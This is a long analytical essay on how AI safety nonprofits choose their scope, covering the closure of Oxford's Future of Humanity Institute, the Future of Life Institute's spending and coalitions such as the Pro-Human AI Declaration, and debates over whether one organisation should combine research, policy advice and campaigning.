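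Critics have also called the AI safety field a "near-monoculture". Studying many problems doesn't prevent this if the researchers come from the same circles. Bostrom and Sandberg, one of his first hires, belonged to the same online community of transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human biology.

### Why the Oxford institute closed

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. According to Nick Bostrom, the institute's director, the university said it was closing the institute because it didn't have the capacity to manage it.

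*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, for which Ough interviewed former staff, describes failings by both the institute and the university. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails, even after the funder and the university had approved it. The university objected when staff travelled without risk assessments or used Gmail instead of Outlook. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. He wrote in a letter to Bostrom that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

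In January 2023, a 1996 email became public in which Bostrom made offensive claims about race. The university suspended him, investigated and concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure.

The number of problems the institute studied did not directly cause any of this. The governance team worked only on AI, and it still left Oxford in 2021 to escape the same faculty's restrictions. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its most productive year for research. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied very large questions, outlasted Bostrom's institute in the same faculty. Ough describes it as "less zany" and easier for academics to recognise as research.

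Covering many subjects made the institute's relations with the faculty harder. The institute employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, and the faculty mainly valued papers in prestigious journals. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. An independent nonprofit with the same range of subjects would have avoided that problem.

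Growth also caused trouble. The institute reached about 40 staff, and Sandberg says one of its mistakes was failing to replace its informal structure smoothly. A focused organisation that grew as fast would also have needed new management, but its director would have had fewer subjects to follow. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. The institute had money, but the faculty limited hiring, so a large part of a £13.3 million grant from 2018 remained unspent.

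### Three problems on the website, mostly one in practice

The Future of Life Institute still lists artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons as focus areas on its website. An older page, *Cause areas*, listed four technological risks. The institute's spending and staffing help show whether its work is still broad in practice.

The Future of Life Institute spent $17.4 million in 2024, including $8.4 million on grantmaking, $5.3 million on policy work and $2.1 million on education and outreach, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). These categories describe kinds of work, so they don't show how the institute divided its spending among problems. The grants that the report highlights are more informative.

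| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $1,850,000 | General support for work on AI |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1,500,000 | How AI affects nuclear, biological, military and cyber risks |
| The Elders, a group of former world leaders | $294,160 | Long-term thinking by political leaders |
| Encode | $250,000 | Young people's campaigning on AI |
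| Tarbell | $150,000 | Journalism about harms from AI |
| University of Virginia | $109,564 | Economics of advanced AI |

About 93% of this money went to projects on AI. More than a third went to a project that connects AI with other dangers, so the institute still funds work on nuclear weapons and biology, but mainly where AI might make those dangers worse. These six grants make up about half of the year's grant money, and the institute chose which ones to highlight, so AI's exact share of the total is uncertain.

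The pattern continued as the institute grew. Its audited *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants. It spent more on marketing and communications than on payroll. Seven of the eight grants it highlights in *2025 Grants* mention AI, and the eighth supports a programme that promotes hopeful visions of the future.

*Our people* lists 38 staff, including 20 in policy. Several job titles refer to AI, but none refers to biotechnology or nuclear weapons. The titles vary much more by audience, with individual staff members dealing with the United Nations, South Korea, the Middle East, American state governments, labour groups and religious communities.

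The Future of Life Institute is therefore close to focused if AI counts as one problem. But *Our work* lists projects on autonomous weapons, deepfakes, job losses, concentration of power and superintelligence. Several of these problems could each support a separate nonprofit, and the Windfall Trust is already one for job losses. By the definition based on problems, the institute is still broad, though nearly all of its breadth is now within AI.

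Open Philanthropy doubted early on that the Future of Life Institute's strengths would carry over to causes other than AI. Its 2016 *Future of Life Institute — General Support* recommended a $100,000 grant, partly to learn how well the institute could work outside AI. The institute was planning a campaign to persuade universities and cities not to invest in companies that make new nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy thought the institute had the right contacts for the campaign, but expected only a weak link between divestment and changes in nuclear policy. It also worried that if the campaign succeeded, the institute would not have the staff to expand it.

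The institute kept working on nuclear weapons for years after that. Its *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced a new $3 million programme of grants for research on the effects of nuclear war. The institute's later concentration on AI fits Open Philanthropy's doubts, but also fits the rush of attention to AI after ChatGPT. The institute could have run the nuclear work well and still decided that AI needed the money more.

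### A wider audience and a single donor

Working on several problems has brought the Future of Life Institute a wider range of allies. Its 2024 open letter with The Elders covered AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and nearly 4,000 people signed it. People who cared about only one of these dangers had a reason to sign, and some may have paid attention to AI for the first time. But signing a letter about four threats is weak evidence that someone supports action on any one of them.

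The institute also campaigned against deepfakes with ControlAI, Encode and the National Organization for Women. It says this coalition played an important part in supporting SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models. The governor vetoed the bill, so the coalition's value depends on whether its members help with later bills. The institute has kept building such coalitions, most recently for the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

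The Future of Life Institute's 20 policy staff cover so many subjects and audiences that some posts have only one person. ControlAI also had one-person teams, in Canada and Germany, but they had a single message to deliver. Someone who represents an organisation on weapons, deepfakes and superintelligence has more to learn and can more easily fall behind on one of them. The institute can partly make up for this by paying other groups that know a subject better, which most nonprofits can't afford to do.

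Working on several problems hasn't given the institute several sources of income. In 2025 it did no fundraising, and one donor supplied 99% of its revenue. In 2024 its income was about $85,000, and it covered nearly all its spending from its endowment. So it doesn't need to add subjects to attract grants, unlike Bostrom's institute, which once did. But its programmes could all lose their money at the same time, so having several of them would do little to protect it in a long slump.

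### Many causes, ten things left to others

The Centre for Effective Altruism serves a movement that works on many causes, but it limits the kinds of work it does. Alongside its plans for 2021, it published a list of ten things it was not focusing on. The list included recruiting people in mid or late career, advising rich donors, raising funds, coordinating donors, giving careers advice, writing new content and building communities around single causes such as AI safety. It also included most research and most support for other organisations and for promising individuals.

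The list had exceptions. For example, the Centre still gave other organisations some help with conflicts and administration, and its local groups sometimes gave careers advice. The Centre mainly ran conferences and an online forum, supported local groups and looked after the health of the community.

A list like this takes little effort to publish. It shows other people which work is going undone and where the organisation won't compete, and it gives staff a ready answer when someone asks for help with something else. It can also correct false impressions of the organisation's role. The Centre admitted that it had sometimes presented itself as the organisation that would determine the movement's future, which may have discouraged others from starting projects. But it had not checked carefully which of the ten gaps were worth filling, and it warned that bad projects could harm the movement's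 reputation, so the list is less reliable as a guide to what a new organisation should work on.

Max Dalton of the Centre cited its history as a reason for narrowing. Dalton thought the Centre was less able to become very good at any one programme when it ran grantmaking, events and several others. It had since spun out its grantmaking funds and Giving What We Can as separate projects. Dalton did not expect returns on the remaining work to fall quickly, because the movement was far from having a strong group at every leading university.

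A commenter named Ozzie wanted at least a few large, general organisations with more than 40 people. He argued that new nonprofits are hard to found and that each needs its own administration, reputation and trustworthy leader. A large organisation can move staff to an urgent new programme or replace a bad manager, but it is much harder to remove the founder of an independent nonprofit. He also doubted that many small organisations would be much more independent if the same few donors funded them all.

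Dalton partly answered this by noting that separate projects can share administration. The Centre handled operations for several projects, and their legal entities together had more than 40 full-time staff and turnover of over $20 million. Dalton also said that a focused organisation could grow large, use up the best opportunities in its area and then expand, which matches the worked example.

Another member of staff explained the limit in terms of Dalton's time. A manager who meets each employee every two weeks instead of every week may do the job substantially worse, so taking even the first few hours away from existing work can do a lot of harm. As a programme matures, its staff need less supervision, and at some point an hour spent on a new project does more good than another hour on an old one. A director who wants to add a problem could therefore ask whether the existing programmes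 would get worse with noticeably less of the director's time.

### A vote on how much to say about causes

In March 2023, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy convened a small working group with members from his organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and the Global Priorities Institute. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had damaged the effective altruism movement's reputation, and AI had begun to advance quickly. The group discussed whether the movement should recruit people through its general ideas or through particular causes, then answered an anonymous survey.

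Members rated how far to shift recruitment towards particular causes, on a scale where 5 meant no change and 10 meant a complete shift. Most answers were between 6 and 8, though one person chose 3. Average support for replacing one of the Centre's three yearly conferences with one about AI or existential risk was 7.9 out of 10. Members seemed to agree mainly because they would learn from trying it, and they were less sure it would be a good permanent change.

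Three of the eight wanted all the Centre's main conferences to be about particular causes or questions, and five didn't. Five thought 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on existential risk and the long-term future, two disagreed and one was neutral. Six thought much of the movement's outreach played down its concern with existential risk in a problematic way.

That last answer points to a drawback of breadth that doesn't appear in budgets. Newcomers may feel misled if an organisation serves many causes while its leaders privately think one matters far more. 80,000 Hours removed much of that problem when it announced its shift to AGI two years later.

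The group had little evidence, met only twice and consisted of funders and leaders. A commenter from a local group in New York thought that people who dealt directly with newcomers would have seen the question differently. The commenter also pointed out that an experienced events team could probably run a conference on existential risk better than a new organisation could. Organisations that serve many causes can test a new subject with their existing staff and methods, which costs much less than founding a nonprofit for it.

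### Companies and campaigners on one board

The Partnership on AI brings companies and civil society groups together on many AI issues. Its *Our Team* page lists board members from Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and universities.

Including both campaigners and companies in one organisation gives campaigners direct access to the companies they want to influence, and lets companies hear objections before they release a product. A recommendation that both sides support should also carry more weight than one from either alone. But getting them to agree is difficult. As a hypothetical example, if 17 board members each had an independent 95% chance of accepting a proposal, and all of them had to accept it, it would pass only about 42% of the time.

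When every group must agree, a few objections lead to too little action. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which any group can act alone and a few mistakes lead to too much action. A majority vote would settle matters faster, but the losing side might then disown the result. Members can also soften a proposal until nobody objects, which is easier when it concerns technical practices, such as documenting how a model works, than when it concerns banning a profitable product.

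A standing partnership has to keep members who disagree, because their disagreement makes its agreements informative. Open letters avoid much of this problem, since people who disagree with a Future of Life Institute letter don't sign it. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020. When a critical member leaves such a partnership, the remaining members may find it easier to agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence of what campaigners will accept.

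## Should campaigners stick to AI risk or join wider causes?

A group that campaigns on AI needs support from people who disagree with it about many other things. It can avoid those disagreements by talking only about AI, or it can win allies by taking up some of their causes. Both approaches had prominent supporters in 2026.

### The case against a second cause

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with an even chance of striking Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress, founds an institute to deflect it and raises money. She also posts about zoning reform in her spare time. She may be right about zoning, but people who see the posts will wonder how worried she really is about the asteroid, and may start to treat it as one more political issue.

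The essay accepts that campaigners need some politics, which it calls "load-bearing", because governments can't license AI developers or sign treaties without it. It calls all other politics "hobby politics", such as a safety researcher's views on immigration or the Middle East, and says that each such view reduces credibility with people who disagree. The whole movement shares that credibility, so one group's remarks can make politicians less willing to listen to another.

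Because groups share the harm from each other's public positions, a group that considers only its own results will take more positions than is good for the others. Suppose a movement has 30 groups, and one takes a stand on housing that brings it donations worth 2 units but harms every group, itself included, by 0.1 units. That group gains 1.9 units, while the movement as a whole loses 1.

The essay therefore proposes three rules for the whole movement. Safety organisations should be formally nonpartisan. They should take no institutional positions on anything except AI and make no endorsements, except perhaps ones related to AI safety. The more public a person's role, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves. The movement should also cultivate advocates on both the left and the right.

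These rules concern what people say, which can be much broader than what they work on. A group whose employees all work on superintelligence would still break the second rule if its director regularly posted about housing.

How much support a campaign loses by taking positions on unrelated issues depends on which legislators object to each one. Suppose each position puts off 15% of legislators. If the objections are independent, only 44% of legislators will object to none of five positions. If the same 15% object every time, 85% remain, but most of the objectors probably belong to one party. That matters a great deal to a group that needs 60 votes in a closely divided US Senate, though it may not matter to one that needs a simple majority.

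### Allies on the left and a common root

One commenter on the essay thought that keeping away from the left had already done lasting damage. In this account, safety-minded people who lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives took jobs at AI companies, which then raced one another. If they had been part of the left, they would have worked against the companies from outside.

The essayist replied that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, which would make an alliance with people who fear its power awkward. The essayist also named Republicans who worry about AI, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. Neither side could show what would have happened if the movement had chosen different allies. But the commenter made a point missing from the essay, that allies affect what a movement's own members believe and where they choose to work, as well as how outsiders see them.

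Another commenter pointed out that many people in the movement see its causes as one, or look for a single root cause behind them. If AI companies race because no institution can make them all slow down together, then repairing institutions might be necessary for reducing AI risk after all. Many AI ethics researchers reason similarly when they trace the harms of AI to older social inequities.

The essay's distinction can't settle such cases, because people who disagree about causes will also disagree about which issues are unrelated. When a group claims to have found a root cause, donors can at least ask it which AI law or company practice its wider reform would change. Even a correct theory of the root cause doesn't make the wider reform more popular with people who oppose it.

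Observers also react differently to similar behaviour. One commenter compared the climate activist Greta Thunberg with Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, who posts about many subjects. The commenter doubted Thunberg's commitment to the climate because of her other causes, but did not doubt Stallman's commitment to free software, and found his arguments over terminology more annoying. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that a serious second cause may damage a campaigner's credibility less than a trivial one.

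### What polarised climate change

The essay's main evidence is the history of climate change. Campaigners had a message that should have appealed to everyone, and they illustrated it with polar bears, yet the issue split the American parties. The essay blames fossil fuel companies for presenting it as a left-wing cause, and notes that the proposed solutions, such as regulation, resembled what the left already wanted. It also blames activists for commenting on so many other subjects that sceptical Republicans came to see climate policy as part of a package.

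Research on public opinion supports only some of this. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) compared climate scepticism in nearly 200 opinion polls with what politicians and others were saying in the news. They measured scepticism by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986. When Democratic politicians voiced more support for climate science, Republican voters later became more sceptical. Changes in opinion did not predict changes in what the politicians said, according to Big Think.

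Polls over time can't rule out a third factor, so the researchers also ran an experiment with nearly 3,000 adults. They showed people a statement about the scientific consensus along with a message from either a Republican or a Democrat, and some respondents became more sceptical because of who was speaking. Big Think reports that earlier research found a similar effect before the Iraq War, which suggests that not only Republicans react this way.

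In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula doubt the popular story that fossil fuel companies misled the public. They write that there is relatively little evidence that the industry's misinformation directly reached or influenced people in a meaningful way. It may still have influenced politicians, who then influenced voters.

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives who followed the news were more likely to doubt climate change, but no more likely to reject evolution. Politicians' rhetoric therefore seems to shape opinion on some scientific questions much more than others. AI risk may resemble climate change in this respect. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that people take cues from politicians on issues they find hard to judge themselves,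 and few voters can assess whether a company will lose control of its AI.

These findings are good evidence for the essay's third rule, because they suggest that who delivers the message matters a lot. They provide little evidence for or against the first two, since none of these studies tested whether activists' other causes turned Republicans away. A campaign could follow both of those rules and still polarise its issue if only Democratic politicians spoke for it. An AI nonprofit can't stop prominent Democrats from backing its bill, but it can try to recruit Republicans first.

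Media messages may also matter less than personal contact. Magnus, an econometrician, found that social pressure shapes American opinion on climate change much more than the media do. That is a reason for campaigners to ally with unions and churches, whose members hear about an issue from people they know.

### What a group is known for

Research on lobbying gives another reason to stay narrow. In a 1990 study of American farm policy, William Browne found that groups tended to claim an "issue niche", a narrow subject on which officials recognised them. They spent their limited resources there and mostly avoided competing with one another. An AI group that officials consult about one subject, such as testing dangerous models, gains similar advantages.

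Michael Heaney argued in 2004 that a group's issue niche is only one part of its identity. Officials also know a group by the people it represents. A teachers' union can speak about AI, pensions and school meals without confusing anyone, because in each case it speaks for teachers.

Many AI safety nonprofits have few or no members, so they depend more on their expertise and on seeming sincere. The essay's rules therefore suit them better than they would suit a union. Alliances are also attractive, because a union can contribute the members they lack, and the nonprofits don't have to take a position on pensions in return.

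Whether a varied alliance helps depends on the issue. In a 2019 article, Wiebke Junk examined lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five Western European countries. Coalitions that combined different kinds of groups were more successful on issues with a lot of public attention, but not on obscure ones. If the same is true in America, a broad alliance should be more useful in a fight over banning superintelligence than in one over a little-known technical standard.

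### Thirty-three principles

In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives, and progressive organisers in the same room as Trump supporters.

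The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute released on 4 March. The institute wrote the preamble, according to *Keep The Future Human* (2026), a version of the text. Seven of the declaration's 33 principles are about keeping humans in charge. They would require off-switches for powerful systems and prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The other 26 cover monopolies, privacy, chatbots that exploit children's emotions, labels on AI-generated content and criminal penalties for some executives.

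The declaration's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Individual signatories include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, also signed, so the declaration has some support on both sides of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety.

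The declaration's website lists about 300 organisations, but that number is a poor measure of its strength. Some names appear twice, and others belong to small businesses such as Travel By Crystal. The large unions and religious groups matter more because they can ask their members to contact politicians.

ControlAI also signed. Joining a broad alliance takes a focused organisation little staff time, but it then has to defend 33 principles instead of one. The principles are all about AI, so signing isn't hobby politics like the astronomer's views on zoning. Still, a legislator who wants a ban on superintelligence but opposes new privacy rights now disagrees with part of what ControlAI has endorsed.

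The range of supporters is the declaration's main strength. If voters take their views from politicians and commentators they trust, it helps to have both Bannon and Rice. But according to the Breakthrough Institute, prominent political figures can repel their opponents' followers, so a Democrat might react badly to Bannon's name. An experiment could test this by showing people the declaration with Bannon's name, with Rice's or with both.

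The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that 69% of 1,004 likely US voters surveyed in February wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. These figures suggest that the principles are popular, but respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with them. The survey asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements, which doesn't show how they would vote if a candidate they liked took the other side.

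### From principles to action

The Future of Life Institute will spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, so the institute is looking for supporters well outside Washington and Silicon Valley.

Five days after releasing the declaration, the institute announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on harms from AI companion apps. They will produce training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. This is a practical result with a politician whom many AI safety groups would struggle to reach. The short gap suggests that talks began before the declaration came out, so the alliance may have had little to do with the Florida partnership. The partnership also addresses companion apps, not the loss of control that the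 institute fears most.

That difference in priorities exists throughout the alliance. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue has Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper observed that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. People can support an off-switch without fearing extinction, but they may stop campaigning once they have won protection for children.

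Each ally can also present the declaration to its own audience. The campaign group Ekō is seeking a million signatures for its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, which attacks tech billionaires for getting "even more filthy rich". That language may attract people on the left who would ignore a safety institute. It may also persuade conservatives that the declaration is a left-wing project, the outcome the essay warns about.

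A more permanent alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, followed on 15 September. Project Liberty's announcement, *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026), lists members from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building, including the Atlantic Council and AI Safety Asia. The coalition has a chief executive, an executive director and a steering committee that includes the Future of Life Institute, the Omidyar Network and the Canadian research institute Mila.

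Through five programmes, the coalition coordinates policy work, helps design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", works with countries other than the US and China, tests campaign messages and tries to create demand for better AI products. Some of these could each occupy a separate nonprofit. The coalition may spare its members from duplicating one another's work, but after less than three months it is too early for laws or products that would show whether it does.

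### Blocking a law and writing one

In 2025, a group of organizations joined to defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls their alliance "almost impossibly broad". He thinks it is very good at stopping things, but doubts that an alliance this varied can help to pass a law, because its members agree on much less about what they would want in one.

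His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would create a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, make those rules easier to enforce and strengthen the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development (known as preemption).

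Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a member of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, ran ads against Trahan that attacked preemption but did not mention the safety provisions. Leicht argues that most of the coalition's members, such as child safety groups and unions, would never accept preemption in exchange for rules about the most advanced AI.

Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, partly because allies can oppose it for different reasons. One may object to its effect on children and another to its effect on jobs, without having to decide which matters more. To pass a bill, they have to agree on what to give up. Opponents of change also start with an advantage. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that policy on most of them stayed the same. Defeating the moratorium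 was a real success, but it is weak evidence that the same groups could pass a law.

The safety groups refused the Trahan-Obernolte draft because they expected a better offer later. Suppose a later law would do twice as much good. If the draft had been certain to pass, waiting would have made sense only if the later law had a better than even chance of passing, and any harm during the delay would raise the odds required. But Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks it almost certainly would never have passed. In that case, rejecting it did little direct harm. He worries more that other politicians will see what happened to Trahan and decide not to propose compromises.

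Later events gave the groups some reason to wait. Leading the Future, a political spending group that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million, but by October 2026 it reported no new donations for the latest quarter, while pro-safety groups were spending more. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) concluded that voters overwhelmingly want AI regulation and that overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard had become untenable. But the Trahan-Obernolte draft included a federal standard, so this doesn't show that the groups were right to reject the draft.

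Leicht wants many more safety organisations, each able to talk to a different political camp. A left-wing populist may avoid anyone with ties to AI companies, while a pro-technology moderate may avoid the usual supporters of regulation. He also argues that a few similar organisations are easier to attack. Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety, lost a New York primary in which rival AI groups spent heavily for and against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so opponents of regulation gained little from the result either.

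This plan conflicts with the essay's first rule. A group that appeals to national security hawks will probably need to sound like them on China, and perhaps on other subjects too. Whether that harms the rest of the movement depends on how far politicians judge similar groups by one another's conduct. If they treat all safety groups as one, the hawkish group's views will put off the left, and the essay's concern is justified. If the groups look independent, each can alienate its own opponents without turning them against the others.

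Until someone measures this, a nonprofit without natural political allies has good reason to follow the essay's rules. A group that one political camp already trusts has more reason to follow Leicht and use that trust to argue for AI safety.

### One demand from many groups

A group that takes many positions has its name attached to all of them. Many groups can instead agree on one demand and leave their other positions out of it. For example, a church and a union that disagree about abortion can both support a law against autonomous weapons without having to explain each other's views.

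Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, have organised this way since 2013. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations, wants new international law to keep the use of force under human control. Its website gives separate arguments about race, gender, young people, the military and technology workers, all in support of the same law. By the middle of a United Nations conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding agreement on these weapons, according to the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

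The Pro-Human AI Declaration combines many concerns and makes many demands. Members of Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, can disagree about which argument matters most without trading one demand for another. They may still disagree about what the treaty should contain, but they have far less to negotiate.

The conference reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A clear majority of states had at first backed a proposal to negotiate binding rules by 2028 (Løvold 2026: *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). About a dozen wanted to finish within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so all 128 parties had to agree (Bot Mutiny 2026: *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, summarising Guardian reporting).

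Over the final night, supporters of a treaty gave up one point after another to win over Russia and the United States. They accepted an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions instead of a protocol, with a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption too. At about two in the morning, the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, and on 21 November the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may have no legal force.

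The campaign's single demand did not cause this failure, and a longer list of demands would have given Russia more to object to. A wider alliance wouldn't obviously have helped either, since most states already agreed. The campaign needed to persuade Russia and the United States or find a forum where they had no veto. A nonprofit deciding how many allies to recruit should therefore first find out whose agreement it needs, because more supporters add little if none of them can influence the people able to block its goal.

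The campaign also may not have created the wide support for a treaty, because some governments had their own reasons to want one. But many organisations with different concerns have worked for one law for over a decade, which is some evidence that such an alliance can last.

Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention produced only limited restrictions. A group of willing states agreed on a full ban in 1997, but Russia and the United States have not joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way could bind the states that want one and might make others more reluctant to use such weapons, but it would not legally restrain the two countries that did most to block it.

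## Should research, policy advice and campaigning share one organisation?

An organisation that has chosen its problem still has to decide how many kinds of work to do on it. Stop Killer Robots has one demand and divides the work among many member organisations. ControlAI also works on one problem, but its own staff draft legislation, brief lawmakers and make videos.

### Four kinds of policy work

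In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht objects to the full-stack approach, in which a group does some research, publicises it and uses it to talk to policymakers. He thinks too many AI safety groups have copied this approach from one another. He says it combines four kinds of work: conveying what experts agree on, researching policy, advocating particular policies to policymakers, and campaigning in public.

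A single bill may require four kinds of work. Before a legislature will require tests of dangerous models, scientists have to establish that the danger is plausible and researchers have to work out which tests would detect it. Someone also has to find sponsors for the bill, and campaigners may have to make voters care about it. Leicht wants the movement to do all of this, but he thinks the different kinds of work can damage one another when a single organisation does them.

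Work that reports expert consensus is the easiest to damage. Leicht compares it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports what climate scientists agree on. Advocacy groups hope that ties to famous scientists will make them seem to speak for experts. He thinks people just as often connect the scientists with the group's more contentious proposals, and opponents can then dismiss the scientists as "biased doomers" promoting a policy.

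Moving the scientists to a separate organisation would only partly fix this, because a scientist who signs a neutral statement in May and endorses a bill in June still links the two, even if different organisations published them.

Public campaigning can make policymakers less willing to meet a group. To make people angry or frightened enough to act, campaigners may need to say outrageous things. Leicht gives the example of a policymaker who has just scraped orange paint off a fur coat and doesn't much want to meet Stop Fur Coats Now. A full-stack group, which combines research, policy advice and campaigning, therefore holds back in public if it wants to keep its access. Since most of the money and skilled staff go to such groups, he says, loud campaigning is left to small fringe organisations that mostly do it badly.

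ControlAI's record is evidence against a strong version of this argument. ControlAI warns the public of human extinction, yet by its own count many of the UK lawmakers it briefs support its campaign. MIRI also reports some influence in Congress, despite an equally alarming message. But neither organisation is known for disruptive tactics such as throwing paint, which politicians may tolerate less readily than an alarming message.

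Leicht's remaining conflict is between policy research and advocacy. Researchers want people in every party to use their findings, and their directors may hope for official posts that are harder to get after a partisan fight. Advocates often do better by taking sides, because politicians value allies who will defend them. When one organisation does both, Leicht thinks the advocates hold back and the researchers lose credibility anyway.

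Organisations whose research depends on AI companies' cooperation have a further reason to avoid campaigning, which Leicht doesn't discuss. METR, for example, needs companies to let it examine models they haven't released, and a company may be less willing to do that for an organisation that is also running advertisements against it. But researchers who avoid all criticism of the companies to keep their access aren't independent.

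### Shared reputational damage

Leicht also argues that outsiders see safety groups as much alike, so when one fails or causes offence, politicians hold it against the others. His example is SB 1047, a California bill to regulate advanced AI, which the governor vetoed. Some groups gambled on getting it past a pro-technology party establishment. When that backfired, he writes, most safety organisations "got caught in the blast".

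Leicht gives no evidence for this, and he doesn't name a group that stayed out of the fight over SB 1047 and later lost access, money or allies. Later events don't suggest lasting damage either. In 2025, an alliance that included safety groups defeated the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 signed a narrower law on advanced AI. Both could have happened despite some damage, so officials' diaries would provide a better test. If Leicht is right, groups that had nothing to do with the bill should have lost nearly as many meetings after the veto as the bill's supporters did.

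His other examples are mixed. He says protests by Extinction Rebellion, a disruptive climate group, brought a backlash against some organisations known mainly for climate work, but not against those with a distinct focus of their own. This is the right kind of comparison, though he cites no measurements. He also says Senator Ted Cruz portrayed GovAI, which began at Oxford, as a foreign agent. Cruz was exploiting GovAI's own ties to another country, so this example doesn't show that blame spreads from one group to another.

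Leicht's premise that safety groups resemble one another has better support. Campos and Schiff describe close ties to major donors and a common culture that grew up around one blog, LessWrong. But similar groups won't necessarily share the blame for each other's mistakes.

Leicht proposes more organisations that each follow a single strategy. Some would research policy and avoid advocacy, while others would campaign in public and leave meetings with policymakers to someone else. He also wants safety groups to disagree openly about legislation, even if this harms them somewhat, so that outsiders can tell them apart.

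Open disagreement between organisations may matter more than how they divide the work. If a full-stack group split into four organisations with the same donors and opinions, an opponent could still attack all four together. One commenter on the essay thought that a small group could present itself as highly conservative while its staff kept up contacts on the other side. Leicht had warned against this kind of pretence, and if a journalist exposed the contacts, the damage would probably spread to everyone involved.

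### The case for combining

Researchers who also give advice find out what companies and officials can use. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), Barnes, METR's founder, described a "pretty strong flow" from its measurements to its policy work. METR works out how an AI system could do serious harm, then designs tests for the abilities it would need. The results help METR decide which safeguards to recommend for a model that shows those abilities.

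METR's policy work also informed its researchers. Its staff helped develop responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stop scaling up its models if their abilities outgrow its safeguards. They first considered prescribing particular safeguards for each situation, but learned that the same safeguard could be cheap for one company and expensive for another. Barnes suggested security as a likely example, because Google already had a team with isolated machines to protect Gmail data and OpenAI did not. A rule for every case would have been either very complicated or far too strict, so METR moved towards letting each company set its own limits. Researchers who only published papers would probably have learned this later, if at all.

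Barnes was defending the combination of research and advice, which is much narrower than a full-stack organisation with a public campaign. Advice took up only about 10% of METR's staff in 2024. One person did most of it, and Barnes told Filan that it was "somewhat separate from the technical work".

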